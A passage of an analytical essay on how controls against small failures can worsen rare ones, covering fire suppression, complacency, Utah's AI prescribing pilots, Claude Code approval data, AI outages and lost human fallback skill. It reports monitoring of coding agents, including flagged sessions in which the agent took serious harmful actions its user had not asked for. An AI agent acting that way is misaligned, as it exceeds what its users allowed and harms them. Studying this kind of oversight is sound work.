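Hanson disputes the fuel explanation for giant sequoia groves. Hanson sorted groves burned in a large 2021 fire into eight classes by the time since their previous fire, and found no significant correlation between that time and the share that burned severely. With only eight data points, the test could easily miss a real effect. Pooled by area, Hanson's figures show that severe fire covered 12% of the land that had burned in the previous 20 years and 25% of the land that had not. This is some evidence for the fuel explanation, though one fire can't settle the question.

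Fire suppression in dry forests is a more plausible case of backfire than levees. The old fires killed few large trees, so putting them out saved little. A severe fire can remove a forest permanently, because the surviving trees are too far away to reseed the middle of a large burn. The average loss of forest could therefore rise even if severe fires remained uncommon. However, Hanson's figures over a longer period suggest the opposite for the sequoias. At the average rate since 1910, which includes both the quiet decades and the recent fires, severe fire would take 680 years to burn an area equal to all the groves, compared with an estimated 232 to 473 years before suppression.

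### Where the paradox fails

Chaparral, the dense evergreen shrubland of central and southern California, naturally burns in severe fires about once every 40 to 90 years. In *Reexamining fire suppression impacts on brushland fire regimes*, Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais (1999) examined records since 1910 for nine counties where shrubland dominates. The number of fires had risen overall, the area burned had not declined in any county, and the average fire had not grown. If suppression had let fuel pile up, fires should have become fewer and larger. In the Santa Monica Mountains, brush only 11 to 20 years old made up 38% of what the large fires burned, more than any other age class.

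Suppression did not produce a calm period in the chaparral, because a growing population kept starting fires. It also seems to have done little to concentrate the burned area in large fires. Keeley and colleagues found that the largest tenth of fires accounted for 75% of the burned area up to 1950 and 79% afterwards, though crews were already fighting fires in the earlier period.

Some forests also burn severely by nature, including high-elevation spruce and fir, and lodgepole pine, whose cones open in the heat. A few decades of suppression should make less difference where fires normally come a century or more apart. Parks and colleagues found 59% more fire than expected at far northern sites, although they had only 35 sites there, in a small area. But *Fire deficit increases wildfire risk for many communities* found little recently burned forest around most Canadian boreal towns, so fuel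 may still build up there.

In parts of eastern North America, the lack of fire has made forests less flammable. Shade-tolerant trees have moved into the oak and pine woods. Parks and colleagues explain that the shade and damp litter from these trees make fire less likely to spread. These woods can still burn severely in a drought.

The fires that kill people are mostly driven by wind rather than by the fuel that builds up when fires are suppressed. The US Geological Survey has published two lists of large Californian fires from 2003 to 2018, *Selected 21st century CA wildfires interpreted as wind-dominated* and *Selected 21st century CA wildfires interpreted as fuel-dominated*. The table gives the totals for each list.

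| | Number of fires | Hectares burned | Deaths | Structures destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind-dominated | 6 | 419,800 | 132 | 31,238 |
| Fuel-dominated | 4 | 347,600 | 0 | 117 |

The contrast is partly because the fuel-dominated fires were in more remote country, where fewer people live. One fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise in 2018, also accounts for 88 of the deaths. But the pattern seems to hold generally in southern California, where fires driven by the Santa Ana winds burn only about half the total area but do most of the property damage, according to *Evidence of increasing wildfire damage with decreasing property price in Southern California*.

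Exposure has grown in these windy places, much as it does behind levees. The Tubbs Fire of 2017 killed 22 people in and around Santa Rosa. A fire in 1964 burned much of the same ground in similar winds and killed no one. The city had about 30,000 people then, compared with about 170,000 in 2017. *Causal analysis of fire regime drivers in California* (Keeley and Syphard, 2025) attributes the damage in the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 to extreme winds and to the houses, which fueled the spread.

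The effect of drought is harder to separate from that of fuel. Keeley and Syphard argue that a shortage of fuel on the ground used to limit fires in California's mixed conifer forests. After a century of suppression there is always enough fuel, so whether these forests burn now depends on how dry they are. A drought today can lead to a fire that the same drought could not have sustained in 1850. In the grassy foothills, fires follow wet winters because more grass grows, and suppression has little effect.

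### Holling and Meffe's general thesis

*Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) argues that the problem extends beyond fire. When managers hold an ecosystem steady, they reduce its natural variation, which makes it less resilient to outside shocks. Control often succeeds at first, and when the system later behaves unexpectedly, institutions tend to respond with more control, as towns do when they raise a levee after each flood. Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" is that managers should instead preserve the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

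Their thesis adds the idea that small disturbances can be useful. A surface fire in the Jemez Mountains removed dead wood and thinned out young trees, so preventing it did harm that nobody saw at the time. But the thesis doesn't specify which variation is critical, and after any disaster a critic can claim that managers suppressed the wrong kind. The eastern woods show that less variation does not always mean more danger, at least from fire. The thesis is most convincing when someone can say in advance how the small disturbances help the system.

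### Choice, stock and selection

Levees and fire suppression can make later disasters worse in three ways, which need different remedies.

| Mechanism | What changes | How fast | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, as in building behind a levee | How much people have at stake | As people move in | Better information, incentives or rules |
| Stock, as in fuel on the forest floor | How severe each fire is | Over decades | Removing the fuel |
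| Selection, as in the suppression bias | Which fires are left to burn | At once | Letting more of the mild fires burn |

People's choices depend partly on what they believe about the risk. In Haer and colleagues' simulation of European floods, damage fell when households judged the risk correctly. Fuel builds up regardless of what people believe. Foresters were warning about it by the early 1970s, but it has kept accumulating in many forests because removing it requires deliberate cutting or burning. Selection, in which suppression removes the mild fires and leaves the extreme ones, requires neither a mistaken belief nor a long wait, but it can mislead people afterwards. Kreider and colleagues note that people who experience only extreme fires are less likely to see any value in mild ones or to support letting them burn.

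All three effects could arise when people rely on a machine. People may choose to depend on it, and might choose differently if they knew more about the risk. Losing skill through disuse is more like fuel building up in a forest, because it happens whatever people believe about the risk, and only practice restores the skill. If the machine takes all the easy cases and leaves people only the hardest, they will fail at a larger share of the cases they handle, even if they are as skilled as ever.

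## Complacency and how it differs from justified trust

It is usually sensible to check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one, because checking takes time and finds fewer errors when the machine is reliable. *Complacency* is checking or preparing less than the evidence about reliability justifies. Suppose an error costs $500 and a check that would catch it costs $2. If the machine makes an error in one case out of 100, each check prevents $5 of expected loss, so skipping it is a mistake. If the error rate is one in 1,000, each check prevents only 50 cents of expected loss, and a person is right to stop checking.

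Behavior alone doesn't show whether someone is complacent. If two people approve everything an AI proposes, and only one has good grounds for thinking its errors are rare, the other is complacent. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call a growing gap between actual and warranted reliance "calibration debt". They suggest that the gap grows because everyday use is mostly satisfactory, while severe failures may be too rare to correct it. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure the gap.

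### Other reasons for taking less care

In *risk compensation*, people respond to a real improvement in safety by taking more risk, and they may judge that risk correctly. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, so fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians were killed. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further, proposing that people return to a target level of risk whatever engineers do, which would cancel out any safety improvement. Later evidence suggests a smaller effect. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, for example, found in 2003 that seat-belt laws saved lives, and saw no sign that belted drivers took more risks.

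*Moral hazard* arises when someone else bears part of the loss. A driver with full insurance on a rental car may squeeze it into a parking space he would avoid with his own car, even though he knows how likely a scratch is.

*Normalization of deviance* is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for a group's gradual acceptance of departures from its own standards because nothing bad has happened yet. Her example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had not expected hot gas to erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. After shuttles returned safely with eroded seals, the engineers began to treat some erosion as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

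The engineers read a warning in their records as reassurance. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reproduced this in an experiment where participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover. A severe storm was almost certain, and it had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels if they drove on. About three quarters of participants drove on when they knew that the rover had come through several storms unharmed, compared with 13% of those who knew nothing about earlier storms, although the stated risk was the same.

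Better evidence should make a complacent person more careful, but it would not affect the driver of the rental car, who already knows the odds.

### What a clean record shows

How much trust a clean record justifies depends mainly on its length. If a machine fails independently with probability *p* in each case, the chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* cases with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

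Someone would have to observe about 30,000 cases without a failure to show that a machine fails less than once in 10,000 cases. The more reliable a machine becomes, the longer it takes to confirm its reliability from experience. Good evidence from elsewhere, such as laboratory tests, can justify more trust than the observed cases alone would.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. Physicians check its work less as its record grows. Under the company's plan, as described in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every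 case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect. (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last.) To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

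If no patient in the first stage had a serious adverse event, the rule of three would put the rate of such events below about 3%. If none of 500 patients had one, it would put the rate below about 0.6%. Neither figure is very reassuring, because a skin cream should cause serious reactions far less often than that, whoever prescribes it. The first figure also reflects the combined performance of the AI and the physicians, since the physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches a patient.

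Agreement with physicians is a better test of the AI itself, but 100 cases are too few to measure it well. Five disagreements in 100 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 10%. If physicians would disagree with an AI 8% of the time, it would still have an 18% chance of meeting the target.

A run of cases without errors also provides little evidence about rare conditions. If one patient in 1,000 has a disease that looks like acne but needs different treatment, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients has it. If the company replaces the model, the earlier cases are evidence about the old model, which no longer makes the decisions.

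Physicians also disagree with one another. In another Utah pilot, an AI made by the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, and with 97% after a second physician had reviewed them, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* The second review therefore removed two thirds of the apparent errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample was small and that the company's own physicians supplied the data. The state's guidance for such pilots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, asks companies to compare the AI's disagreements with human reviewers against the right baseline, which is how often humans disagree among themselves.

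Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, warns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, but reducing checks is complacent only if the evidence doesn't support it, and much about these pilots looks more like learning than complacency. Nolla published its conditions at the start, and its AI can't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. Sampling also keeps adding to the record. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and started getting 1% of them wrong, a 10% sample would have a 63% chance of including an error in the first month and a 95% chance within three months.

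The requirements are stricter in a pilot where mistakes could do more harm. Legion, whose AI must pass patients to a clinician if it detects suicidality or mania, needs over 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office reports in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that a human practitioner still had to authorize every Doctronic renewal after about three months. The state's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also limits moral hazard by forbidding the company to disclaim liability for harm that the AI causes.

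Loosening the checks would become complacency if anyone treated the record on 500 acne patients as evidence about oral drugs, or assumed that it applied to a new model without checking again.

### How well people monitor reliable machines

All of this assumes that the people who check are paying attention, which psychologists doubted long before language models. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers use a simple flight simulator. The volunteers steered, managed fuel and monitored an automatic system that was supposed to handle engine faults. They caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept switching between high and low, although average reliability was about the same. Volunteers whose only task was to monitor the system caught nearly all of them.

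Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later objected that a missed fault does not prove complacency. Even an ideal monitor with three tasks sometimes has to look away from the gauges, so proving complacency requires knowing how often that monitor would have looked at them. The objection is fair and applies to most of the experiments since.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on how people perform when a machine takes over more or less of a task. The more the machine did, the better people performed while it worked and the worse they performed when it failed. The harm was clearest when the machine went from presenting information to choosing what to do. Complacency may explain only part of this, because people who no longer make the decisions also lose track of the situation, however hard they try to concentrate.

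Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment with 181 professional recruiters comes closer to testing the backfire claim. The recruiters assessed résumés with help from an AI whose accuracy he varied. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, which was reasonable. But their final assessments were less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse AI, so the loss of effort more than cancelled the improvement in the AI.

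Experiments with language models have found similar problems, though the results are harder to interpret. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received only sound advice. But because the comparison group had correct advice, the gap doesn't show how the physicians would have done without AI. People can also trust AI too little. Singh and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

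The largest recent test concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask its user to approve each action. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one approval request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

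These testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so moral hazard may explain some of the result. Anthropic also published the test to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. Still, a clearly dangerous command is easy to recognize, and missing it almost nine times out of ten is hard to explain without inattention.

Inattentive reviewers would also distort a record like Nolla's, because a physician who approves everything always agrees with the AI. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, an AI that was wrong one time in five would still show 97% agreement. Physicians who answer for a prescription are surely more careful than the testers were, and having two review it independently helps. But the only way for a pilot to measure their care is to include some prescriptions known to be wrong.

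### Approving less and interrupting more

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to take individual actions, according to Anthropic. This alone is not evidence of complacency, because most of the commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they seem to save their attention for the decisions where their judgment matters most. But many have also stopped reading the individual requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had set up rules that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off.

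People give an AI agent more freedom as they gain experience with it. According to data that Anthropic published in February 2026, reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and after roughly 750 sessions, they do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. If they had simply stopped paying attention, interruptions should have fallen.

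This is evidence against complacency, but there are two reasons to give it less weight. Users who switch approvals off can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead, so some increase in interruptions is to be expected. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic describes a gradual accumulation of trust but notes that some users may just be changing a default they dislike. Among its own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which fits growing trust, better models or both.

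Some of that trust is probably earned. Anthropic has also found that people who know more about the subject of a task get more work out of Claude per instruction and succeed slightly more often. But personal experience is weak evidence about rare disasters. A user with 750 sessions and no disaster can conclude only that fewer than about 0.4% of sessions end in one. For someone who runs 500 sessions a year, that could still mean up to about two disasters a year. The estimate also assumes that the model stayed the same across all 750 sessions.

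In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for most individual and team accounts. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. The testers had refused only six of the 116 that it let through, so requiring their approval as well would have made little difference. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different tasks. On this evidence, a typical user who relies on the automated check instead of approving each command is showing justified trust. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

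### Why employers may stop paying for vigilance

An employer could try paying reviewers to stay attentive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in a mathematical model that this gets more expensive as AI gets more reliable, a result they call the *human-AI contracting paradox*. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, AI errors are rare but can be very harmful, and staying alert for them takes effort.

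As a simplified example, suppose that checking a case takes effort worth $1 to the worker and always catches any AI error, and that an uncaught error costs the firm $5,000. The firm can't see whether the worker checks, only whether the case turns out well, so it pays a bonus for good outcomes. If the AI makes an error with probability *p*, checking raises the worker's chance of the bonus by *p*. The bonus must therefore be at least $1/*p* to make checking worthwhile, so the required bonus grows as errors become rarer.

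| AI's error rate | Expected loss prevented by a check | Bonus needed for each case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 | $10 |
| 1% | $50 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $5 | $1,000 |

The firm pays this bonus in almost every case, because nearly all cases turn out well anyway. At an error rate of 10%, the bonus is well worth paying. At 1%, the firm would pay $100 to prevent a loss of $50, so it stops paying for checks, even though a check takes only $1 of effort. With these numbers, the firm stops paying for vigilance once the error rate falls below about 1.4%, although checking is worth the effort down to 0.02%. According to Singh and colleagues, a firm in Bastani and Cachon's model may even prefer a less reliable AI, because keeping workers alert then costs less.

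The result depends on what the firm can observe and how it can pay. If it could confirm each error a worker caught, then at an error rate of 0.1% it could pay $1,000 per catch, an average of only $1 a case. But the worker might then go months without a bonus, and would have a reason to report errors that aren't there. The firm could also lower the basic salary to make up for the bonus, but only as far as the law and the worker's other job offers allow. Singh and colleagues mention another model, by Siderius and colleagues, in which the most profitable pay does not steadily rise or fall as AI improves. Many people also check carefully out of professional pride or fear of blame, so vigilance would cost the firm less than in the example.

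The worker in this example stops checking because the firm bears the loss. This is moral hazard rather than complacency, since she knows the error rate exactly. A warning about overtrusting AI would therefore give her no new information.

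## Hidden dependence on AI

*Hidden dependence* is reliance that shows only when people lose the thing they rely on. Attentive reviewers can protect a firm from an AI's mistakes, but they can't help when the AI stops working. The damage then depends on whether anyone can still do the work without it.

Suppose two accounting firms each use AI to prepare 100 tax returns a day, with the same error rate. One day the AI stops working. Staff at the first firm finish 80 returns by hand, and staff at the second finish 10. The day before, nobody could have told the firms apart by counting returns or errors. The second firm might have looked better run, because it paid for fewer experienced accountants.

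The direct way to measure a firm's dependence on AI is to take the tool away and see how much work still gets done. But the result of this *removal test* depends on how long the removal lasts and how complete it is. An hour without AI mostly delays work, while a month without it gives the firm time to hire people or find another tool. If only one person loses the tool, they can ask a colleague who still has it. And if people can get around the removal, the test mainly measures how hard it is to do so.

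### The lock service that hardly ever failed

The clearest engineering example comes from Google and doesn't involve AI. Chubby is a *lock service*, a program that lets many computers agree on which of them is in charge. If two copies of a database both acted as the main copy, they could overwrite each other's changes. So each copy requests a lock from Chubby, which gives it to only one of them. A program that can't reach Chubby may have to stop, even if it has no fault of its own.

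Mike Burrows, who designed Chubby, complained in 2006 that Google's developers rarely thought about the chance that it would fail. One team's system, which ran on hundreds of machines, started a recovery lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby elected a new main server, even though the election itself normally takes seconds. He estimated that this multiplied the effect of a single failure by a hundred, both in duration and in the number of machines affected.

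In the fourth chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, Marc Alvidrez describes what happened later. The chapter is about *service level objectives*, targets for how well a service should perform, such as answering 99.99% of requests. Google ran a global version of Chubby with copies in different regions, so that trouble in one region would not stop it. It failed so rarely that other teams began to build services on the assumption that it never would. When it did fail, their services failed too, often in ways the public noticed.

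Google's solution was to make Chubby fail more often. If no real failure has brought its availability below target in a quarter, engineers take it down on purpose. (A target of 99.99% would allow about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter.) A team whose product can't work without Chubby therefore finds out soon after building it.

The engineers who made this mistake worked for the same company as the people who ran Chubby. They could have asked how reliable it was meant to be, but they judged it by its past performance. Their dependence is hard to blame on ignorance of technology, and ordinary customers of an AI company know much less about the service they are buying.

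Alvidrez gives no figures for the damage, so the case can't show that Google would have been better off with a less reliable Chubby from the start. It does support the offset claim and the more practical point that a company can discover a dependence with less damage during a planned outage than during an unplanned one.

Google has other reasons for not making a service too reliable. Google's *Embracing Risk*, the chapter before, calls an availability target "both a minimum and a maximum", mostly because of cost. One more step in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the step before. Users may not notice the improvement, because on a smartphone that works 99% of the time they can't tell 99.99% reliability from 99.999%.

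That last argument doesn't apply to Chubby, because its users are other programs in data centers, which don't reach it through an unreliable phone. AI models have both kinds of user. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe may not notice a failed request among a phone's other small annoyances, but software that calls a model thousands of times an hour is in the same position as the programs that relied on Chubby.

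### Germany's vulnerability paradox

The German interior ministry's 2009 strategy for protecting critical infrastructure describes the same pattern in public utilities as a *vulnerability paradox* (*Verletzlichkeitsparadoxon*), in which the less often a country's supplies fail, the more harm each disruption does. It attributes this to a false sense of security. The average German customer loses power for only about 12 minutes a year, excluding exceptional events, so few households see any need for a camping stove or a battery radio.

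Some of this dependence is sensible. A supermarket can reasonably rely on electric doors, tills and freezers in a country where the power almost never fails, and preparing for outages is expensive. Most firms in Nigeria, where power cuts are frequent, own or share a generator. A power cut probably does less harm to a Nigerian firm than to a German one, but the Nigerian firm pays for its generator all year round.

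The paradox is a statement in a policy document and would be hard to test. Rich countries have reliable power and also more equipment that needs it, so a blackout would do them more damage even if reliability had no effect on how people prepare. A fair test would need two places that are equally rich and differ only in how often the power has failed.

### People who lost ChatGPT

Italy carried out the largest early removal of an AI tool. On March 31, 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, using public records of their work on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

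An early analysis of Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban, covering about 8,000 GitHub users, found that Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. A later version of the study, with about 36,000 users, found no overall change in productivity. During the ban, less experienced programmers produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks.

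Beginners did better after losing ChatGPT, though they should have suffered most if they had depended on it. They may have been spending more time fixing its code than it saved them. But the removal was far from complete. Italians searched more for tools that disguise a user's location, and other AI coding assistants still worked.

The ban also happened too early to be good evidence of how much people rely on AI in late 2026. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began, so hardly anyone had reorganized their work around it or had time to forget how to program. Programmers were copying pieces of code from a chat window. Losing an agent that writes over 90% of a company's merged code, as Claude does at Anthropic, would disrupt work much more.

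Outages are a cleaner test than a ban in one respect, because nobody has time to find a way around them. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading volume in the American stock market fell during early ChatGPT outages, especially for companies that had just been in the news. It seems that some investors were using ChatGPT to make sense of news and didn't go back to reading it themselves when it was down.

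This is good evidence that investors used the tool, but it doesn't show that they were worse off without it. Investors who missed a trade may have avoided a bad one, or made the same trade an hour later. These outages also happened before AI agents were widely used, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how an outage would affect trading now.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed ten knowledge workers, all frequent users of language models, who gave the models up for four days and kept diaries. Their work stalled at steps they had been leaving to a model. Doing those steps themselves also reminded some of them what they valued in their profession. They found it hard to opt out because using a language model had become a normal expectation at work.

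A sample of ten people is too small to show how common any of this is. The experiment also differed from a general outage because the participants' colleagues still had their models. Participants could ask those colleagues for help, but also had to keep up with their AI-assisted pace. In a general outage nobody would have that help, although deadlines might be relaxed because everyone would be stuck.

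### September 3, 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had trouble on the morning of September 3, 2026, in something closer to a general outage. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to be down at once, as Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* while it was still going on. The table gives times in UTC, four hours ahead of New York.

| Service | Start | End | Cause given by the company |
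|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | Outage at its Memphis compute center |
| ChatGPT and Codex, first incident | 14:43 | 15:17 | Routing error |
| ChatGPT and Codex, second incident | 14:58 | 16:55 | None announced |

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the start times for Claude and Grok, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) lists OpenAI's second incident separately, though some news reports combined it with the first. Ticong (2026) calculates in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that all three services were affected together for 93 minutes. That is the time from OpenAI's first errors to Claude's recovery, so it includes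 most of the second incident.

Many people suspected that the outages had a single cause. An anonymous blog post, The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), said they showed that rival assistants depend on the same few cloud and network companies. But Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare reported no major incident at the time, according to CircleID, and none of the three AI companies has confirmed a common cause.

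Coincidence isn't a very good explanation either. If each service had trouble 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three would have trouble at once for about 30 seconds a year. At 5%, the overlap would be 66 minutes, so the estimate depends heavily on how many minor incidents one counts.

Claude and Grok quite possibly failed for the same reason. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologized to its "impacted compute partners" for the failure in Memphis, and Anthropic is one of its partners. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX stock market filing in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, SpaceX's data centers in the Memphis area. The two services began having problems within seven minutes of each other. Claude's users received error messages that indicate an overloaded server, according to IsDown's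 *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). One would expect such errors if Anthropic had suddenly lost some of its computers. Still, Anthropic has not named the supplier behind its "infrastructure issue".

The case for linking ChatGPT's problems to Memphis is much weaker. They began more than an hour later, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. People who could not use Claude or Grok may have switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it, a possibility that The AI Downside also raises. That explanation would fit the second incident better than the first.

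If Memphis explains the incidents at both Claude and Grok, the only remaining coincidence is the one at ChatGPT. If ChatGPT has one two-hour incident a week, the chance that it overlaps a given three-hour period is about 3%. That is low but not astonishing, especially since nobody writes articles about weeks without an overlap.

The cause of an outage matters to anyone planning for the next one. A firm that pays for both Claude and Grok so that it can switch if one fails may be relying on the same data center for both without knowing it. If the two services failed for separate reasons, switching should work nearly every time.

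### What stopped and what did not

The outages affected more than chatbots. Anthropic told Gizmodo (*All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now*) that Claude's website, its coding and office agents, and the interface that connects other companies' software to Anthropic's models were all partly down. Grok failed on its website, in its mobile apps and on the social network X, and some OpenAI customers lost access to both ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex.

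Some AI remained available. IsDown lists several of the largest Claude models as affected, but not Sonnet, a mid-sized model. The AI Downside reports that Sonnet kept working and that many sessions already under way continued. Google's Gemini may have been available throughout. Some users complained about it, but Google had not confirmed an outage, and the public record for its cloud service showed none.

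The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) said, roughly, that the world surprisingly did not stop that morning. It added that when Claude is down, programmers have to write their own code again. This is a journalist's impression, and news reports listed the products that failed without measuring how much work their customers lost. A customer who lost three hours could often catch up by the evening, so the episode is mild evidence that people can get through a morning with less AI, but almost no evidence about how they would manage a week without any.

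A person can open another chatbot in a few seconds, but a program that uses one company's model can switch automatically only if engineers have set this up beforehand, as Ticong points out. Ticong suggests that firms test their backup plans by temporarily removing their main model. Employees should then be able to finish the same task with the backup, without asking for new access, rewriting their instructions or waiting for an engineer.

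This removal test is limited because it replaces one AI with another. A firm that normally used Claude and kept Grok as its backup could have passed it in August and still had neither on the morning of September 3. The firm would have to remove both to learn whether its staff could manage without AI.

### How often AI services fail

Chubby's users stopped planning for failure because they almost never saw one. AI services are not yet that reliable. Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. It used US reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026 to count the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of reports. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, the count rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 16 in the fourth and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface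 has shifted* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

Reports rise with use as well as with outages, so these figures do not show that AI services became eight times less reliable. Ookla based each service's threshold on its median over the whole period, so the threshold is low by the end for a service that has grown quickly. Suppose a service gets 10 reports on an ordinary day at the start, 100 in the middle and 500 at the end because it has more users. If its median is 100, a day needs more than 1,000 reports to count. An outage at the start would have to multiply the usual number of reports by more than 100 to count, while one at the end would only have to slightly more than double it.

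Claude fits this description closely. Ookla counted almost no reports about it in early 2025, a steady flow from mid-July as more people adopted it, and nearly three times as many in March 2026 as in February. Some of the increase may well reflect real problems, since a company that gains customers this fast can run short of computers, but Ookla's count doesn't distinguish them from the effect of having more users.

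Growth also can't explain everything in the data. ChatGPT's median number of daily reports was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, which suggests that it became more reliable. Yet it had four of the five worst days of any AI service in the period, including one in December 2025 with about 68,000 reports. This combination of fewer everyday problems and occasional very large outages fits the claim that failures become rarer but worse, although ChatGPT's failures would draw more reports than other services' anyway because it has so many users.

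Ookla also points to failures at the cloud companies that AI services run on. Amazon Web Services had a major failure on October 20, 2025, and Microsoft Azure had another nine days later. Both showed how quickly a fault in the cloud can reach people who use AI. Most of those people don't know which cloud company their chatbot runs on, so they can depend heavily on that company without having chosen to.

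Frequent outages should limit hidden dependence by reminding people that a service can fail, as anyone who used Claude regularly in early 2026 knew. This suggests that the kind of dependence Google found with Chubby will become a bigger problem if AI services get more reliable. But short outages don't prepare people for long ones. A programmer who has been through thirty short outages has mostly learned that the service comes back within hours, and may have waited each time instead of trying to work without it.

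## The loss of human fallback capacity

Programmers can wait out an hour-long AI outage, but if it lasts a month, somebody has to write code without the AI. That takes people with the skill, enough of them to do the work, and beginners to replace them when they retire. It may also take written procedures for doing so and older equipment that still runs. Any of these can disappear while the others remain.

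Suppose a hospital has ten radiologists who each read 50 scans a day. It buys an AI that does most of the reading and keeps four radiologists. Some years later, each of them can read only 40 scans a day unaided. Without the AI, the hospital could now read 160 scans a day instead of 500. Most of that loss comes from having fewer radiologists, so testing the skills of the remaining four would not reveal it. If the hospital has also let the license for its old viewing software expire, it may not be able to read any scans without the AI.

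A lost skill is easier to restore when the tools and knowledge it depends on survive elsewhere. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s and started again in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disable GPS. It could restart because other people still made sextants, published almanacs and knew how to use them.

Research on AI has concentrated on individual skill. There is some evidence about beginners and very little about procedures or equipment.

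### Bainbridge's ironies

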